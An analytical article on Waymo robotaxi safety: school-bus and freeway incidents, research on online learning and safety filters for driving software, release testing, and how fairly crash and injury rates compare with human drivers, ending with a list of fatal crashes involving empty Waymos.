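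Koopman replies that Waymo's 24 violations came from a local fleet of about 200 cars, or 12 for every 100 cars, whereas he puts the figure for Austin's human drivers at around 1%. His comparison leaves out mileage. Waymo's fleet averages about 1,300 miles per car each week, roughly six times as far as a typical American car, so the gap shrinks from about twelvefold per car to about twofold per mile. Even that estimate is rough, because robotaxis and private cars may meet school buses at different rates, and a fair comparison needs violations per encounter. Koopman's stronger point is that about 98% of the drivers whom Austin cited in the autumn term did not receive a second citation, while Waymo's software kept repeating the offence.

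A company can correct its whole fleet faster than any government could retrain millions of human drivers. Waymo took 18 days from deciding on the school-bus update to installing it in the last car, and it restricted driving near likely floods on the day of the incident. But a quick update helps only if engineers have found every important cause, and the school-bus and freeway incidents continued after Waymo thought it had dealt with them. Restricting where the cars drive is more dependable because it works even before anyone understands the fault.

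If another driver runs into a stopped robotaxi, the crash data count the collision against the fleet. But the data do not record when a stopped robotaxi delays an ambulance, and they are more likely to miss a crash between two other cars trying to get around one.

None of this disproves Waymo's lower injury rate. The company estimates that it has prevented 841 injury crashes, and the unmeasured harm would have to be enormous to offset that. The estimate should already account for a January 2026 crash, still under investigation by federal agencies, in which a Waymo car struck and injured a child near a Santa Monica school. So the incidents are a weak argument for taking existing robotaxis off the road altogether.

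These failures are a better argument against rapid expansion. Waymo reportedly plans to increase its fleet to 20,000 cars, and a fault or power cut that stopped the same share of a fleet that size would block far more streets. A serious school-bus fault got through Waymo's testing and reached the whole fleet, and the company's account of the fix proved too optimistic. The same evidence supports Koopman's narrower demand that companies withdraw from situations their cars can't yet handle, and return only once outsiders can check the fix. California has already imposed a limit of this kind by barring Waymo from freeways but allowing it on city streets.

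## The case for and against letting driving software adapt

A Waymo car that drives into a closed freeway lane will probably make the same mistake at the next one, because its software almost certainly stays fixed until engineers release an update. Some engineers think the car should start correcting itself immediately. Shen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Online Active Learning Architecture for Safety-Critical Control Systems* that a model with fixed parameters has to interpret every new situation through what it learned before deployment, and that more training data alone can't solve this. Their examples are the Cruise car that dragged a pedestrian and repeated collisions with stationary emergency vehicles. They propose a design but leave the driving tests to later studies.

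The Cruise example doesn't help their case much, because the car met that situation once, had only moments to respond, and had no earlier mistake to learn from. Learning on the road is more promising when unfamiliar conditions last. Fog can persist for hours, and drivers in a new city may behave differently for as long as the car works there. Fang, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Coordinating Perception and Planning for Test-Time Adaptation in End-to-End Driving*, note that dense fog, changes in brightness and sensor noise can sharply increase a driving model's errors.

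### Learning from wrong predictions

*OEL-AD* sets out a complete online method. Suppose again that a cyclist is riding towards a parked van. The car's planner proposes several paths and gives each a probability, p. The method measures how undecided the planner is by calculating the entropy of those probabilities:

H = −Σ p log p.

If the planner gives one path 95% and another 5%, H is about 0.20. If it gives them 50% each, H is about 0.69. When H rises above a set threshold, the software updates itself:

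1. It picks the 35 objects that have the most influence on the planner, which would probably include the cyclist.
2. It takes its prediction of where each object will be at the next time step.
3. At that time step, the perception module reports where each object actually is.
4. The software squares the distance between each predicted and observed position and averages the results. A half-metre error about the cyclist contributes 0.25.
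5. It changes the parameters of the perception and prediction modules slightly, in the direction that would have made this average smaller.

The last step is ordinary gradient descent:

new parameters = old parameters − η × gradient of the error,

where η, the learning rate, is only 0.0000003. Nobody has to label any data, because the next moment supplies the answer. The method doesn't adjust the planner directly. It aims to give the planner better information.

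The researchers tested the method on nuScenes, a dataset of recorded drives in Singapore and Boston, where traffic keeps to opposite sides of the road. They trained a model in one city and let it adapt to recordings from the other. These were the results for plans three seconds ahead:

| Trained in | Tested in | Collision rate, fixed model | Collision rate, adapting | Position error, fixed model | Position error, adapting |
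| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Singapore | Boston | 0.459% | 0.377% | 1.43 m | 1.36 m |
| Boston | Singapore | 0.797% | 0.753% | 1.85 m | 1.84 m |

The collision rate fell by 18% in Boston, or about one fewer collision per 1,200 plans, and by 6% in Singapore, or about one fewer per 2,300. The results have no confidence intervals, so the gains could be due to chance, especially the smaller one. Object detection barely changed.

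All of these collisions are hypothetical. The car in the recording follows its original route whatever the model plans, and no other road user reacts to the plan, so a bad decision never makes the next one harder.

Fang and colleagues add a check before each update takes effect. Their method changes about 0.11% of a model's parameters in about 20 milliseconds. It then reruns the previous moment's planning to predict where the car should be now, and compares that prediction with the car's actual position. If the updated model does no better than the old one, the method discards the update. Under severe disturbances, the method on average recovered 36% of the lost path accuracy and reversed 30% of the increase in collision rate.

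This check is probably weaker on the road than in the test. A human drove the recorded car, so the method compared the model's predictions with a competent driver's actions. A robotaxi would compare its predictions with its own driving, which could be wrong in the same way. Fang and colleagues also reset the parameters for each new scene or sample, so their results are weak evidence about a car that learns for weeks.

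### Trial and error behind a safety filter

In reinforcement learning, the software instead tries actions, receives a numerical reward for good results and a penalty for bad ones, and adjusts its behaviour to increase its reward. Waymo trains its driving model this way in simulation, and researchers have used the technique for controllers that smooth traffic. Trial and error on a real road could injure people, so Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Safe Execution*, present SOAR-Flow, a system that places a safety filter between the learning software and the vehicle.

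The filter combines two tools from control engineering. Model predictive control uses a model of the vehicle to predict where different series of steering and speed commands would lead over a short period. It chooses the best series, applies only the first command and repeats the calculation with new measurements. A control barrier function, h, expresses safety as a number that is positive inside the safe region, zero at its edge and negative outside it. For a car approaching an obstacle, h could be the gap minus the smallest acceptable gap. At every predicted step, the filter requires

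h(next step) ≥ ρ × h(now), with 0 ≤ ρ < 1.

If ρ is 0.8, a car with 10 metres to spare must still have at least 8 metres after one step and 6.4 after two. It can approach the limit only more and more gradually, and can never cross it.

The learner proposes a nearby point to aim for, and the filter predicts the drive towards it. If the predicted drive meets the requirement, the car follows it. Otherwise the filter substitutes a safe alternative, and the learner trains on that correction. It also learns to estimate how often it will need correcting later, which encourages it to act early to avoid those corrections.

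The guarantee depends on the filter always finding a safe alternative and on the accuracy of its model. If model error can leave the margin up to ε below what the inequality requires at each step, the car could end up as far as ε/(1 − ρ) past the limit. With ρ at 0.8, an error of 10 centimetres per step allows a breach of up to 50 centimetres. Engineers can add a buffer of that size, but buffers don't protect pedestrians the sensors have missed.

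In the MetaDrive simulator, a policy that had only imitated recorded driving completed 70% of its test runs safely. After a million steps of practice behind the filter, SOAR-Flow completed 100%, even when the researchers turned off the barrier corrections during testing. A simpler reinforcement learner completed only 42%, so more practice can make a car drive worse than it did at the start. A conventional controller with the same protection and no learning also completed 100%, and its reward was almost identical to SOAR-Flow's (350.0 against 352.3). In the simulator, learning mainly brought a weak policy up to the standard of a good fixed controller.

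Li and colleagues also used an uncrewed ground vehicle on obstacle courses. The learned policy succeeded in 19 of 20 trials on a corner it had not practised, and the conventional controller succeeded in 17. This difference could easily be due to chance. The researchers froze the learned policy before this test.

An expert can take the place of the filter. *Self-Aware Active Learning Enables Continual Improvement in Autonomous Driving* (Hu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes SAGE, a system that hands control to an expert when its predicted risk passes a threshold, then learns from what the expert does. SAGE lowers the threshold in unfamiliar surroundings. When the simulated route changed, ordinary learners had more collisions, while SAGE's performance dropped less and recovered sooner. In simulations based on Waymo recordings, SAGE collided in 8.8% of ordinary traffic scenes and a standard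 learner in 21.2%.

Even the better figure is far too high for a public road. The expert is a larger problem, because Hu and colleagues used a policy they had already trained on the new route. A robotaxi entering a new city has no such expert, and if it did, the company could let the expert drive instead.

### What learning can break

All these methods change the software after its last test. If Waymo's 4,488 cars each learned separately, they would soon all be running different versions, and engineers investigating a crash would first have to work out what that car had learned. Separate learning would also make it harder for regulators to approve the software and for researchers to measure how any one release affects crashes.

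An advantage of separate learning is that a fault one car learned would not reach the whole fleet the way the school-bus fault did. But cars that use the same learning method in the same fog might well develop the same fault.

Learning new skills can also erase old ones, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. The same parameters support many skills, so a change that improves one can damage another. A common remedy is replay, which mixes stored examples of earlier situations into the new training. Lin, Li and colleagues (2025, *H2C*) used replay in models that predict other road users' paths. This reduced forgetting by 22.71% on average, so much of the problem remained.

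*ContinualDrive* asks whether updates improve on the planner already in service. Its researchers took two planners to stand in for deployed software and trained them further on recordings of seven groups of driving scenes, one group after another. They then ran the updated planners in simulations built from recorded traffic. Across 24 runs, no update method measurably improved on the original planner. The table shows one run of each planner with two of the methods, on 56 scenarios:

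| Planner | What the update changed | Driving score, before and after | Scenarios newly failed | Scenarios newly passed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PlanTF | All parameters | 0.528 → 0.258 | 19 | 4 |
| PlanTF | Small added modules, with replay | 0.528 → 0.454 | 9 | 5 |
| Diffusion Planner | All parameters | 0.823 → 0.538 | 14 | 3 |
| Diffusion Planner | Small added modules, with replay | 0.823 → 0.828 | 1 | 2 |

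On average, PlanTF's losses were already present when the planner had just finished training on a group of scenes, so forgetting was not their main cause. The updated planner drove worse in simulation than the original in all 12 of PlanTF's runs, even though it matched the recorded human paths more closely in half of them. This is a reason to doubt how much the gains on recordings in *OEL-AD* and in the work of Fang and colleagues would improve actual driving.

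These losses don't show that fleet learning fails. The researchers trained on one group at a time and kept the last version from every run, while a company can retrain on all its data and discard a version that tests badly. Training on all seven groups together recovered much of the loss, but the planners still did not beat the originals.

A car that learns from its own output can also reinforce its own errors. In *OEL-AD*, the "observed" position of the cyclist comes from the same perception module that the method updates. If that module places the cyclist half a metre too far left, the prediction module learns to reproduce the error. *Rethinking the Teacher-Student Framework for Test-Time Adaptation* (2026) describes the general problem, in which a model trained on wrong labels gets worse and then produces worse labels. One popular safeguard takes the labels from a slowly moving average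 of past versions of the model. According to the paper's analysis, this delays the build-up of errors over long periods but does not prevent it.

The errors can build up until the model stops working. *Controlling Temporal Pseudo-Label Marginals for Stable Online Test-Time Adaptation* (2026) tested an existing method called EATA on distorted photographs. EATA collapsed in four of eight runs with aggressive settings and in none of three with stable ones. The paper's own stabilising method prevented collapse in all the aggressive runs. A car in sudden fog needs to adapt quickly to benefit at all, and these results suggest that doing so could make its model collapse, although image recognition is much simpler than driving.

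### A trusted controller in reserve

One compromise, called the Simplex architecture, is to let complex software change but keep a simpler, verified controller as a backup. A monitor checks the complex software and switches to the backup when it detects a threat to safety. The safety argument then rests mainly on the monitor and the backup, which change much less.

But a monitor catches only the dangers it checks for. Tsai and Hariri (2026), in *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving*, simulated highway trips in which a faulty planner skipped required checkpoints or sent the car into restricted areas. A Simplex monitor that checked for immediate driving hazards detected none of these faults, and the car completed 44% of its trips, the same as with no monitor. A monitor that also predicted whether the car could still complete its trip within the rules raised this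 to 73%. Waymo's freeway problem was similar. Its cars entered closed lanes without hitting anything, so a monitor that looked only for collisions might have missed the problem.

The simple controller also needs a safe action to take. Stopping is usually safe on an empty road. But pulling over was dangerous in the Cruise crash, and stopping was a problem for the ambulance in Austin.

### Proofs that cover a range of conditions

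A fixed safety limit has to assume the worst conditions, such as poor brakes or a slippery surface. In *Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs*, Feng, Zhu and colleagues (2025) let the limit relax as the system measures its surroundings. Before the system runs, they prove it safe for every value in a range that an unknown quantity could take. Measurements then narrow the range, and the original proof still applies.

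Their main example is a train that must stop before a certain point. At speed v, with a guaranteed braking rate b, it needs a distance of v²/2b to stop. A "shield" allows the train to accelerate only if it could still stop in time afterwards, and otherwise applies the brakes. At 20 metres per second, a train with a guaranteed braking rate of only 0.5 m/s² needs 400 metres to stop. If engineers then measure the brakes and find that they deliver at least 0.8 m/s², the train needs 250 metres and can safely brake later.

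Because measurements contain noise, the designers set a safety budget, ε, which is the largest acceptable probability that the system will ever become unsafe, such as one in a million. Each new estimate uses up some of the budget, and the software is not allowed to pick out the measurements that give the most convenient answer. If the model's assumptions also hold, the system stays safe with probability at least 1 − ε.

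Feng and colleagues' shielded systems never crashed in simulated case studies with trains, a robot and aircraft, but the studies did not include a car. A car might use this approach to estimate how slippery a road is, since its stopping distance follows much the same equation as the train's. Writing an equation for the limits of what a cyclist can do would be far harder.

### Freezing and retesting each release

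The most cautious compromise is the release cycle that robotaxi companies already use. A car can't respond to a new problem until the next release is ready, so longer retesting delays the response.

Bombarda, Carminati and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Analysis of CPSs Over-the-air Updates*, studied how to choose tests for software updates. They simulated adaptive cruise control and lane keeping with seven kinds of vehicle in 22 driving scenarios. The full set of 224 tests took 59 hours. Their method, CRISP, uses results from before the update to find the tests that came closest to failure, and runs those first. For example, if the car must stay at least 20 metres behind the one ahead and its closest approach was 22 metres, the margin was 2 metres. When all seven vehicles have similar margins in a scenario, CRISP can also save time by testing only the one with the smallest margin and assuming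 that the others would get the same result.

The researchers tried five updates that changed how the systems behaved, including one that limited the cruise control to 10% of its braking force. On average, running the tests in CRISP's order revealed failures earlier than running them in a random order. Skipping as many tests as the method allowed saved three to four hours per update, out of roughly 10 to 15. The remaining tests still found 79% of the failures on average, but only 32% for an update that made the lane-keeping controller plan less far ahead.

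Saving a few hours is a poor reason to miss two-thirds of the failures, especially as a company can run simulations in parallel. Changing the order of the tests doesn't miss any of those failures if engineers still run every test. Bombarda and colleagues found that CRISP worked less well when an update changed behaviour so much that the old margins were no longer a good guide. That is a particular concern with neural networks, because retraining can change their behaviour in almost any situation. For the release that caused Waymo's school-bus fault, CRISP would have put school-bus tests near the front only if the previous version had come close to failing them.

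A release test should also compare the new version with the one in service, scenario by scenario, as *ContinualDrive* does. If an update fixes four failures but introduces four others, the pass rate stays the same, even though the new failures might all involve school buses.

None of the driving studies above tested its method on public roads:

| Study | Approach | Where the researchers tested it |
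| --- | --- | --- |
| *OEL-AD* | Online learning from predictions | Recorded drives |
| Fang and colleagues | Online learning with a check on each update | Recorded drives, with some simulation |
| *ContinualDrive* | Offline updates | Recorded drives and simulation |
| Li and colleagues | Reinforcement learning behind a filter | Simulation and a test vehicle |
| Hu and colleagues | Learning from an expert | Simulation and a mobile robot |
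| Tsai and Hariri | Monitor with a fallback controller | Simulation |
| Bombarda and colleagues | Choosing tests after an update | Simulation |

Waymo has driven all of its driverless miles with frozen software releases. Those miles can't show that frozen software is safer than software that learns on the road, which has no comparable record. But the measured benefits of online learning are still too small and uncertain to justify giving up a configuration that engineers have tested. Letting software adjust a few physical estimates within proven limits is easier to defend. Companies could also run an online learner in the background of a robotaxi, without control of the car, and compare its predictions with those of the frozen software.

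## Is the comparison with human drivers fair?

Waymo's 82% reduction in injury crashes depends as much on the human benchmark as on Waymo's count, and the benchmark is harder to measure. Police never learn of many crashes, road agencies estimate mileage from samples of traffic, and people drive different cars from robotaxis, on different streets and at different hours. Some of these factors bias the comparison in favor of robotaxis, and others bias it against them.

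### Minor bumps and missing reports

Until June 2025, the Standing General Order required companies to report almost any physical contact with a driverless car. Waymo estimates that 41% of the vehicle collisions it reports changed each vehicle's speed by less than 1 mph. Human drivers rarely report such bumps, so raw counts make robotaxis look far worse by comparison.

People also fail to report many crashes, which makes human drivers look safer than they are. NHTSA estimates that police never hear about 32% of injury crashes, so Waymo divides the police count by 0.68. Without that correction, its human benchmark would fall from 3.77 to 2.56 injury crashes per million miles, and its reduction in those crashes from 82% to 74%. The 32% is a national figure and may not hold in every city. But Waymo also reports an 82% reduction in airbag crashes, for which it makes no such correction.

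IIHS dealt with both problems by reading the crash reports and asking whether a reasonable person would have told the police about each crash if the car had carried no costly sensors and no company name. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) describes the full study.

They started with 1,692 federal records from July 2021 to December 2024. Removing duplicates left 977 separate incidents. They then dropped 239 that happened off public roads or with the automation off, or that were not really crashes, and two more with inadequate descriptions. Of the remaining 736, they judged 80 reportable and 79 possibly reportable. They kept both groups, which together make up the 22%.

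Waymo's cars accounted for 89 of those 159 crashes, 64 of them in driverless operation. The human side covers 222 billion miles in the same urban areas, and both sides exclude freeways:

| City | Waymo miles (millions) | Waymo crashes | Crash rate, Waymo | Crash rate, human | Difference | Injury crash rate, Waymo | Injury crash rate, human |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Phoenix | 28.2 | 31 | 1.10 | 4.63 | −76% | 0.25 | 1.33 |
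| San Francisco | 16.0 | 25 | 1.56 | 2.40 | −35% | 0.31 | 1.27 |
| Los Angeles | 5.2 | 6 | 1.16 | 4.01 | −71% | 0.39 | 1.73 |
| Austin | 0.6 | 2 | 3.60 | 3.48 | +4% | 0 | 1.42 |
| All four | 50.0 | 64 | 1.28 | 4.06 | −68% | 0.28 | 1.49 |

The 95% confidence interval for the overall reduction runs from 60% to 75%. Austin's result, 3% in the paper and 4% in IIHS's summary, is based on two crashes. The overall human rate gives most weight to Phoenix and Los Angeles, where people drive the most. Weighting the cities by Waymo's miles instead changes the reduction only from 68% to 67%.

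The screening greatly affects the comparison. Waymo's driverless cars had 372 of the 736 crashes, or about 7.4 per million miles. Without any screening, their crash rate would be 83% higher than the human rate.

Judging old crash descriptions is subjective, but only a large error would erase Waymo's advantage. The researchers judged 64 of Waymo's 372 crashes reportable, and its rate would match the human rate only if about 203 were. Across all companies, federal records mention police involvement in 16% of the crashes that the researchers judged not reportable. Adding 16% of Waymo's rejected crashes would bring its total to about 113, which would still put its rate 44% below the human rate. The researchers may also have counted too many, since the records mention police in only 68% of the crashes they were confident were reportable.

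### One crash, two vehicles

In the earlier example, two people each drove 100 miles and then hit each other, giving a rate of 1 crashed vehicle per 100 miles but 0.5 crashes per 100 miles. If a robotaxi drives 100 miles and collides with somebody else's car, the company counts 1 crash per 100 miles, because it doesn't include the other car's mileage. The robotaxi crashed as often per mile as each of the two people, but it looks twice as dangerous when its rate is compared with 0.5.

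US crashes involve about 1.8 vehicles on average, so counting crashes for human drivers but vehicles for an automated fleet nearly doubles the fleet's apparent risk relative to human drivers. Waymo and IIHS both avoid this mistake by counting vehicles on each side. If Waymo's human injury benchmark counted crashes instead, it would fall to roughly 2.1 per million miles, and the reduction would shrink from 82% to about 68%.

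Waymo also excludes crashes in which nothing touched its car or its car was parked in a valid space. This lowers its count, but police data on human drivers also exclude such vehicles.

### Streets and hours

Robotaxis go where their riders want to go, which is often the busiest part of a city. Chen, Scanlon and colleagues (2024), in *Dynamic Benchmarks*, worked out how much this matters. All of them work at Waymo. They divided three counties into cells of a little over one square kilometre and estimated the human crash rate, λ, in each. They then averaged those rates, weighting each cell by the miles, m, that Waymo drove there:

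benchmark = Σ(m × λ) ÷ Σm.

Suppose human drivers have 10 crashes per million miles downtown and 2 in the suburbs, and drive half their miles in each. Their average is 6. The fair benchmark for an automated fleet that drives 80% of its miles downtown is 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 2 = 8.4.

In San Francisco, this weighting raised the benchmark for police-reported crashes by 38%, from 5.86 to 8.08 per million miles. It raised the benchmark by 14% in Phoenix and 21% in Los Angeles. Comparing Waymo with a county average would therefore make its cars look worse than they are.

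The correction can also lower the human crash rate used for comparison. Waymo drove most of its first 100,000 driverless miles in San Francisco in the Sunset, a neighbourhood with relatively few crashes, so the county average was too high a benchmark. Such averages may also make other companies that start in quiet districts look safer than they are.

Waymo also drives more at riskier hours. In San Francisco, it drove 40.5% of its miles between 6:30 pm and 3 am, compared with 24.1% for all drivers. Weighting by time of day alone raised the benchmark by 5% for injury crashes and 16% for airbag crashes. It lowered the benchmark for fatal crashes by 2%, though with a wide margin of error. The data on human driving hours date from 2016. Waymo's published benchmark doesn't adjust for time of day, so it probably understates the company's advantage slightly.

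Weather, by contrast, biases the comparison in Waymo's favor, because Waymo's cars stop operating in the heaviest fog and rain, while the human benchmark includes people who drive through them. Chen and colleagues could not correct for this because nobody records how far people drive in such weather. The effect is probably small, since such conditions are uncommon in the places they studied.

### Why San Francisco shows both 35% and 90%

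IIHS found 35% fewer crashes in San Francisco, while Waymo reports 90% fewer injury crashes there. Most of the difference arises because the IIHS figure covers every crash a person would typically report. For injury crashes alone, IIHS's rates of 0.31 and 1.27 give a reduction of 76%.

The 35% is probably too low even as a measure of all crashes. Agencies have to report only injury crashes to California's crash database, and some report few or none of the others. In IIHS's data, injury crashes make up 53% of human drivers' crashes in San Francisco but 29% in Phoenix. If San Francisco had Phoenix's mix, its human crash rate would be about 4.4 and Waymo's reduction about 65%. That estimate is generous to Waymo, because the damage threshold for reporting a crash is $300 in Arizona and $1,000 in California.

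The federal estimate of miles driven around San Francisco jumped 29% in 2024, and the human crash rate fell from 2.72 to 2.03. Teoh and colleagues suspect the jump reflects a data error or a change in the state's reporting. Waymo drove most of its San Francisco miles in 2024.

The remaining gap, between 76% and 90%, comes from the injury benchmarks. Waymo's is 6.71 and IIHS's is 1.27. IIHS used the whole urban area, including Oakland, although Waymo was driving almost entirely in San Francisco itself. For police-reported crashes, Chen and colleagues' unweighted rate for San Francisco County is 2.44 times IIHS's rate for the wider area. If the same ratio holds for injuries, the two benchmarks nearly agree:

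1.27 × 2.44 (county only) × 1.38 (Waymo's streets) × 1.47 (unreported injuries) ≈ 6.3.

Waymo didn't get its larger reduction by leaving out its own crashes. It puts its injury rate in San Francisco at 0.67, more than twice IIHS's figure of 0.31, partly because it counts any alleged injury. IIHS generally left out cases in which someone complained of pain but then left the scene.

For injuries, 90% is therefore closer to the truth than 35%. But the 90% figure relies on three large adjustments, and an error in any of them would change it.

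### Comparing crashes without mileage

Doyeon Jang's *Where ADS Crashes Differ* avoids estimating mileage by comparing only the mix of crash types. A language model sorted the companies' crash descriptions into the categories NHTSA uses for its national sample of police-reported crashes. The comparison covers 828 crashes from 2021 to 2024, up to 576 of them in driverless operation.

Jang used two filters to remove minor bumps. One kept only crashes with an injury, a tow or an airbag deployment, and the other applied a reasonable-person test like IIHS's. Jang accepted a difference only if it appeared under both filters and several other variations.

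Two differences passed. Crashes in which one vehicle turns across another's path, such as a left turn in front of oncoming traffic, made up 0.23 to 0.46 times as large a share of automated vehicles' crashes as of human drivers' crashes. For single-vehicle crashes, the share was 0.19 to 0.56 times as large.

The language model correctly classified only 74% of the crashes that Jang could check. For single-vehicle crashes, its errors strengthen the result, because it put too many crashes in that category and missed none. Jang could not directly check the turning category, but the model would have had to miss more than half of the turning crashes for its errors to explain the whole difference.

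Jang also found that tows in the federal data can mislead about how serious a crash was. In the full set of records, which runs into 2026, only the automated car needed a tow in 791 crashes, while the other vehicle needed one in 159. Companies often tow a car that can't resume driving itself, even if the damage is slight. Backing crashes look 10.3 times as common among driverless cars as among human drivers if every tow counts as a sign of a serious crash, but none remain if only the other vehicle's tow counts.

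In rear-end crashes, driverless cars hit the car ahead about once for every eight times another driver hit them (ratio 0.12, 95% confidence interval 0.05 to 0.23). For human drivers as a group, the ratio is exactly 1.

This could mean that driverless cars rarely hit anyone, or that they brake abruptly and other drivers hit them more often. Jang's method, quasi-induced exposure, assumes that how often a car is hit depends only on how much it drives. In *Building Scientific Consensus on the Crash Safety Performance of Automated Driving Systems*, Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues think such methods are probably ill-suited to driverless cars, because software that does all the driving can affect every type of crash.

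For Waymo, IIHS's mileage data make abrupt braking an unlikely explanation for Jang's result. In two-vehicle crashes, Waymo's cars ran into the vehicle ahead 91% less often per mile than human drivers did. Other drivers ran into the back of them 40% less often, although the confidence interval for that figure just includes no difference. The data also support the inference that when Waymo's cars are in rear-end crashes, they are usually the ones hit, as they were in 13 of the 15 in IIHS's sample.

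### Dawn, dusk and turning

An earlier study appears to contradict Jang on turning. Abdel-Aty and Ding (2024), in *A matched case-control analysis of autonomous vs human-driven vehicle accidents*, matched each of 548 California crashes involving cars with automated driving systems to five crashes involving human-driven cars on the same type of road, at or near the same place and at a similar time. The odds that the car was turning were 1.99 times as high in the automated-car crashes as in the human-driven ones (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 2.8). The odds that the crash happened at dawn or dusk were 5.25 times as high (2.6 to 10.8), while the odds of rain were only about a third as high.

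Abdel-Aty and Ding interpret these ratios as differences in the risk of crashing. But every case in the comparison is already a crash, so the ratios describe only the mix. Suppose that over some distance people have 10 crashes at dawn or dusk and 190 at other times, while robotaxis have 5 and 19. The robotaxis have halved their crashes in poor light, yet their odds ratio for dawn and dusk is 5:

(5 ÷ 19) ÷ (10 ÷ 190) = 5.

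The dawn and dusk result is also fragile. It reverses in the full data, before matching and with Level 2 cars included, where 3.5% of automated cars' crashes and 4.9% of human drivers' crashes happened at dawn or dusk. Because the matching already controls for time of day, much of the remaining difference in light may come from the season or from how the two databases record light conditions.

The turning result isn't directly comparable with Jang's for three reasons. Abdel-Aty and Ding's data include test cars that a person was driving. In the full data, a person was driving in 72% of the cases where a test car rear-ended another vehicle. California also required companies to report any amount of damage, and the study doesn't mention filtering out minor bumps. Finally, "turning" covers every kind of turn, including those where another driver hits the car from behind, while Jang isolated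 turns across another vehicle's path.

Low sun might still cause problems for cameras. Testing that would require mileage by hour and lighting, which Waymo does not publish.

### Newer cars and empty seats

Waymo's software looks somewhat better than it is because its cars are new. The Swiss Re figures imply that newer human-driven cars have about 20% fewer injury claims.

The human benchmark also includes drunk, distracted and aggressive drivers. They belong in it if the aim is to estimate what happens when robotaxis replace ordinary driving. Sober, attentive drivers would be a harder standard, but nobody has a reliable estimate of how many miles they drive.

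Robotaxis could also be compared with ride-hail drivers, who do the same job. *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (2024) compared robotaxis in San Francisco with Uber and other ride-hail drivers, but Waymo had reported only about a million driverless miles there. Waymo says public data on ride-hail crashes still don't cover a wide range of outcomes.

Empty cars have a larger effect on the comparison. In IIHS's sample, 31 of Waymo's 64 crashes involved an empty Waymo. Of those, 81% caused only property damage, compared with 55% of the crashes in which the Waymo had passengers.

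Jang measured how much this affects severity. Someone was hurt in 65.6% of the human crashes but in only 28.1% of the driverless ones, a gap of 37.5 percentage points. Among driverless cars with passengers the share was 43.8%, which narrows the gap to 21.8 points. Empty cars therefore account for about 42% of the original gap:

(37.5 − 21.8) ÷ 37.5 ≈ 42%.

This adjustment is imperfect because trips with passengers may use different routes, hours and speeds from empty ones.

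The 42% applies to how often a crash hurts someone, and most of Waymo's advantage comes from having fewer crashes. If all its crashes caused injuries as often as those with passengers on board, its injury rate would rise by about 56%, from 0.67 to 1.04, which would still be 72% below the benchmark.

### How far the advantage could shrink

A rough way to test Waymo's result is to remove the corrections that help it and add those that count against it, one after another. Each row below keeps the changes from the rows above:

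| Change | Waymo injury crashes per million miles | Human injury crashes per million miles | Reduction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Waymo's published comparison | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% |
| Ignore unreported human injuries | 0.67 | 2.56 | 74% |
| Ignore which streets Waymo uses | 0.67 | 1.86 | 64% |
| Treat every robotaxi as occupied | 1.04 | 1.86 | 44% |
| Compare only with newer cars | 1.04 | 1.49 | 30% |

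The third row applies San Francisco's street correction, the largest for injury crashes, to every city. The last two rows combine results from different samples, so they are approximate.

The 30% figure is deliberately harsh because it omits the corrections for unreported injuries and Waymo's choice of streets, which reintroduces known errors. Keeping those two corrections and adjusting only for passengers and newer cars gives a reduction of about 65%. That is a more reasonable estimate of how much safer the driving itself is, while 82% is a better estimate of the effect on injury crashes per mile as the fleet operates today.

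None of these changes reverses the result for injuries. Only counting every minor robotaxi contact in the total reverses a result, and that compares bumps people would never report with crashes they did report.

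## What the record can say about deaths and rare failures

Waymo's injury rate is still lower than human drivers' after harsh adjustments to the human benchmark, but a fleet can cause fewer injuries without causing fewer deaths. Deaths are too rare to have much effect on an injury total. In 2013, US crashes killed 32,719 people and injured 2.3 million, or about 70 for every death (Kalra and Paddock, *Driving to Safety*, RAND, 2016). A fleet with 82% fewer injury crashes would still have as many fatal crashes as human drivers if each of its injury crashes were 5.6 times as likely to kill someone (1 ÷ 0.18). That could happen if the software prevented most ordinary collisions but in rare cases failed to recognise a pedestrian on a fast road.

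### How 275 million miles follows from the death rate

Kalra and Paddock asked how far a fleet would have to drive without a death to show that it was at least as safe as human drivers. They used the 2013 rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, which gives a chance of a death in any one mile of

F = 1.09 ÷ 100,000,000 = 0.0000000109.

The chance of driving one mile without a death is R = 1 − F, and the chance of driving n miles without one is Rⁿ. If a fleet with the human death rate would get through n miles without a death only 5% of the time, a clean record over that distance gives 95% confidence that the fleet's rate is no higher. The confidence level is C = 1 − Rⁿ, so

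n = ln(1 − C) ÷ ln(R) = ln(0.05) ÷ ln(1 − F) ≈ 275 million miles.

A good shortcut is to divide 3 by the rate, because ln(0.05) is almost exactly −3.

In 2016, Google's fleet was far from that distance. It had driven about 1.3 million miles in autonomous mode, and Kalra and Paddock calculated that 100 cars averaging 25 mph day and night would need 12.5 years to cover the full distance. Waymo's 271.3 million driverless miles through June 2026 fall just short of the target, and the fleet almost certainly passed it in July. But the calculation assumes no deaths, and Waymo's record now includes at least one.

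### Deaths in crashes with driverless cars

At least three people have died in crashes involving a car with nobody in the driver's seat. All three cars were empty Waymos.

- **San Francisco, January 2025.** The Waymo was one of six vehicles hit at a traffic light. NBC Bay Area described the crash as the first fatal one involving a driverless car.
- **Tempe, Arizona, September 14, 2025.** Waymo's federal report, which appears in Platform Aeronaut's *NHTSA SGO crash report*, describes a car slowing to turn right into a parking lot, with its indicator on, as a pedestrian crossed the entrance. A motorcycle ran into its rear left corner while it was doing 8 mph. The rider fell into the road, where a passing car hit them and drove off. Police later caught up with that driver, according to FOX 10 Phoenix's *Waymo involved in deadly Tempe crash, PD says*.
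- **Dallas, August 7, 2026.** A car hit a man, who then hit a Waymo in the opposite lane, according to the police account in CBS News' *Man dies after being hit by car* (2026). Alvarez (2026), in *Waymo involved in a fatal accident in Dallas (not at fault)*, writes that the Waymo had slowed.

The list leaves out the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Tempe in 2018, because the car had a safety driver. It may also miss deaths abroad, since the Standing General Order covers only US roads.

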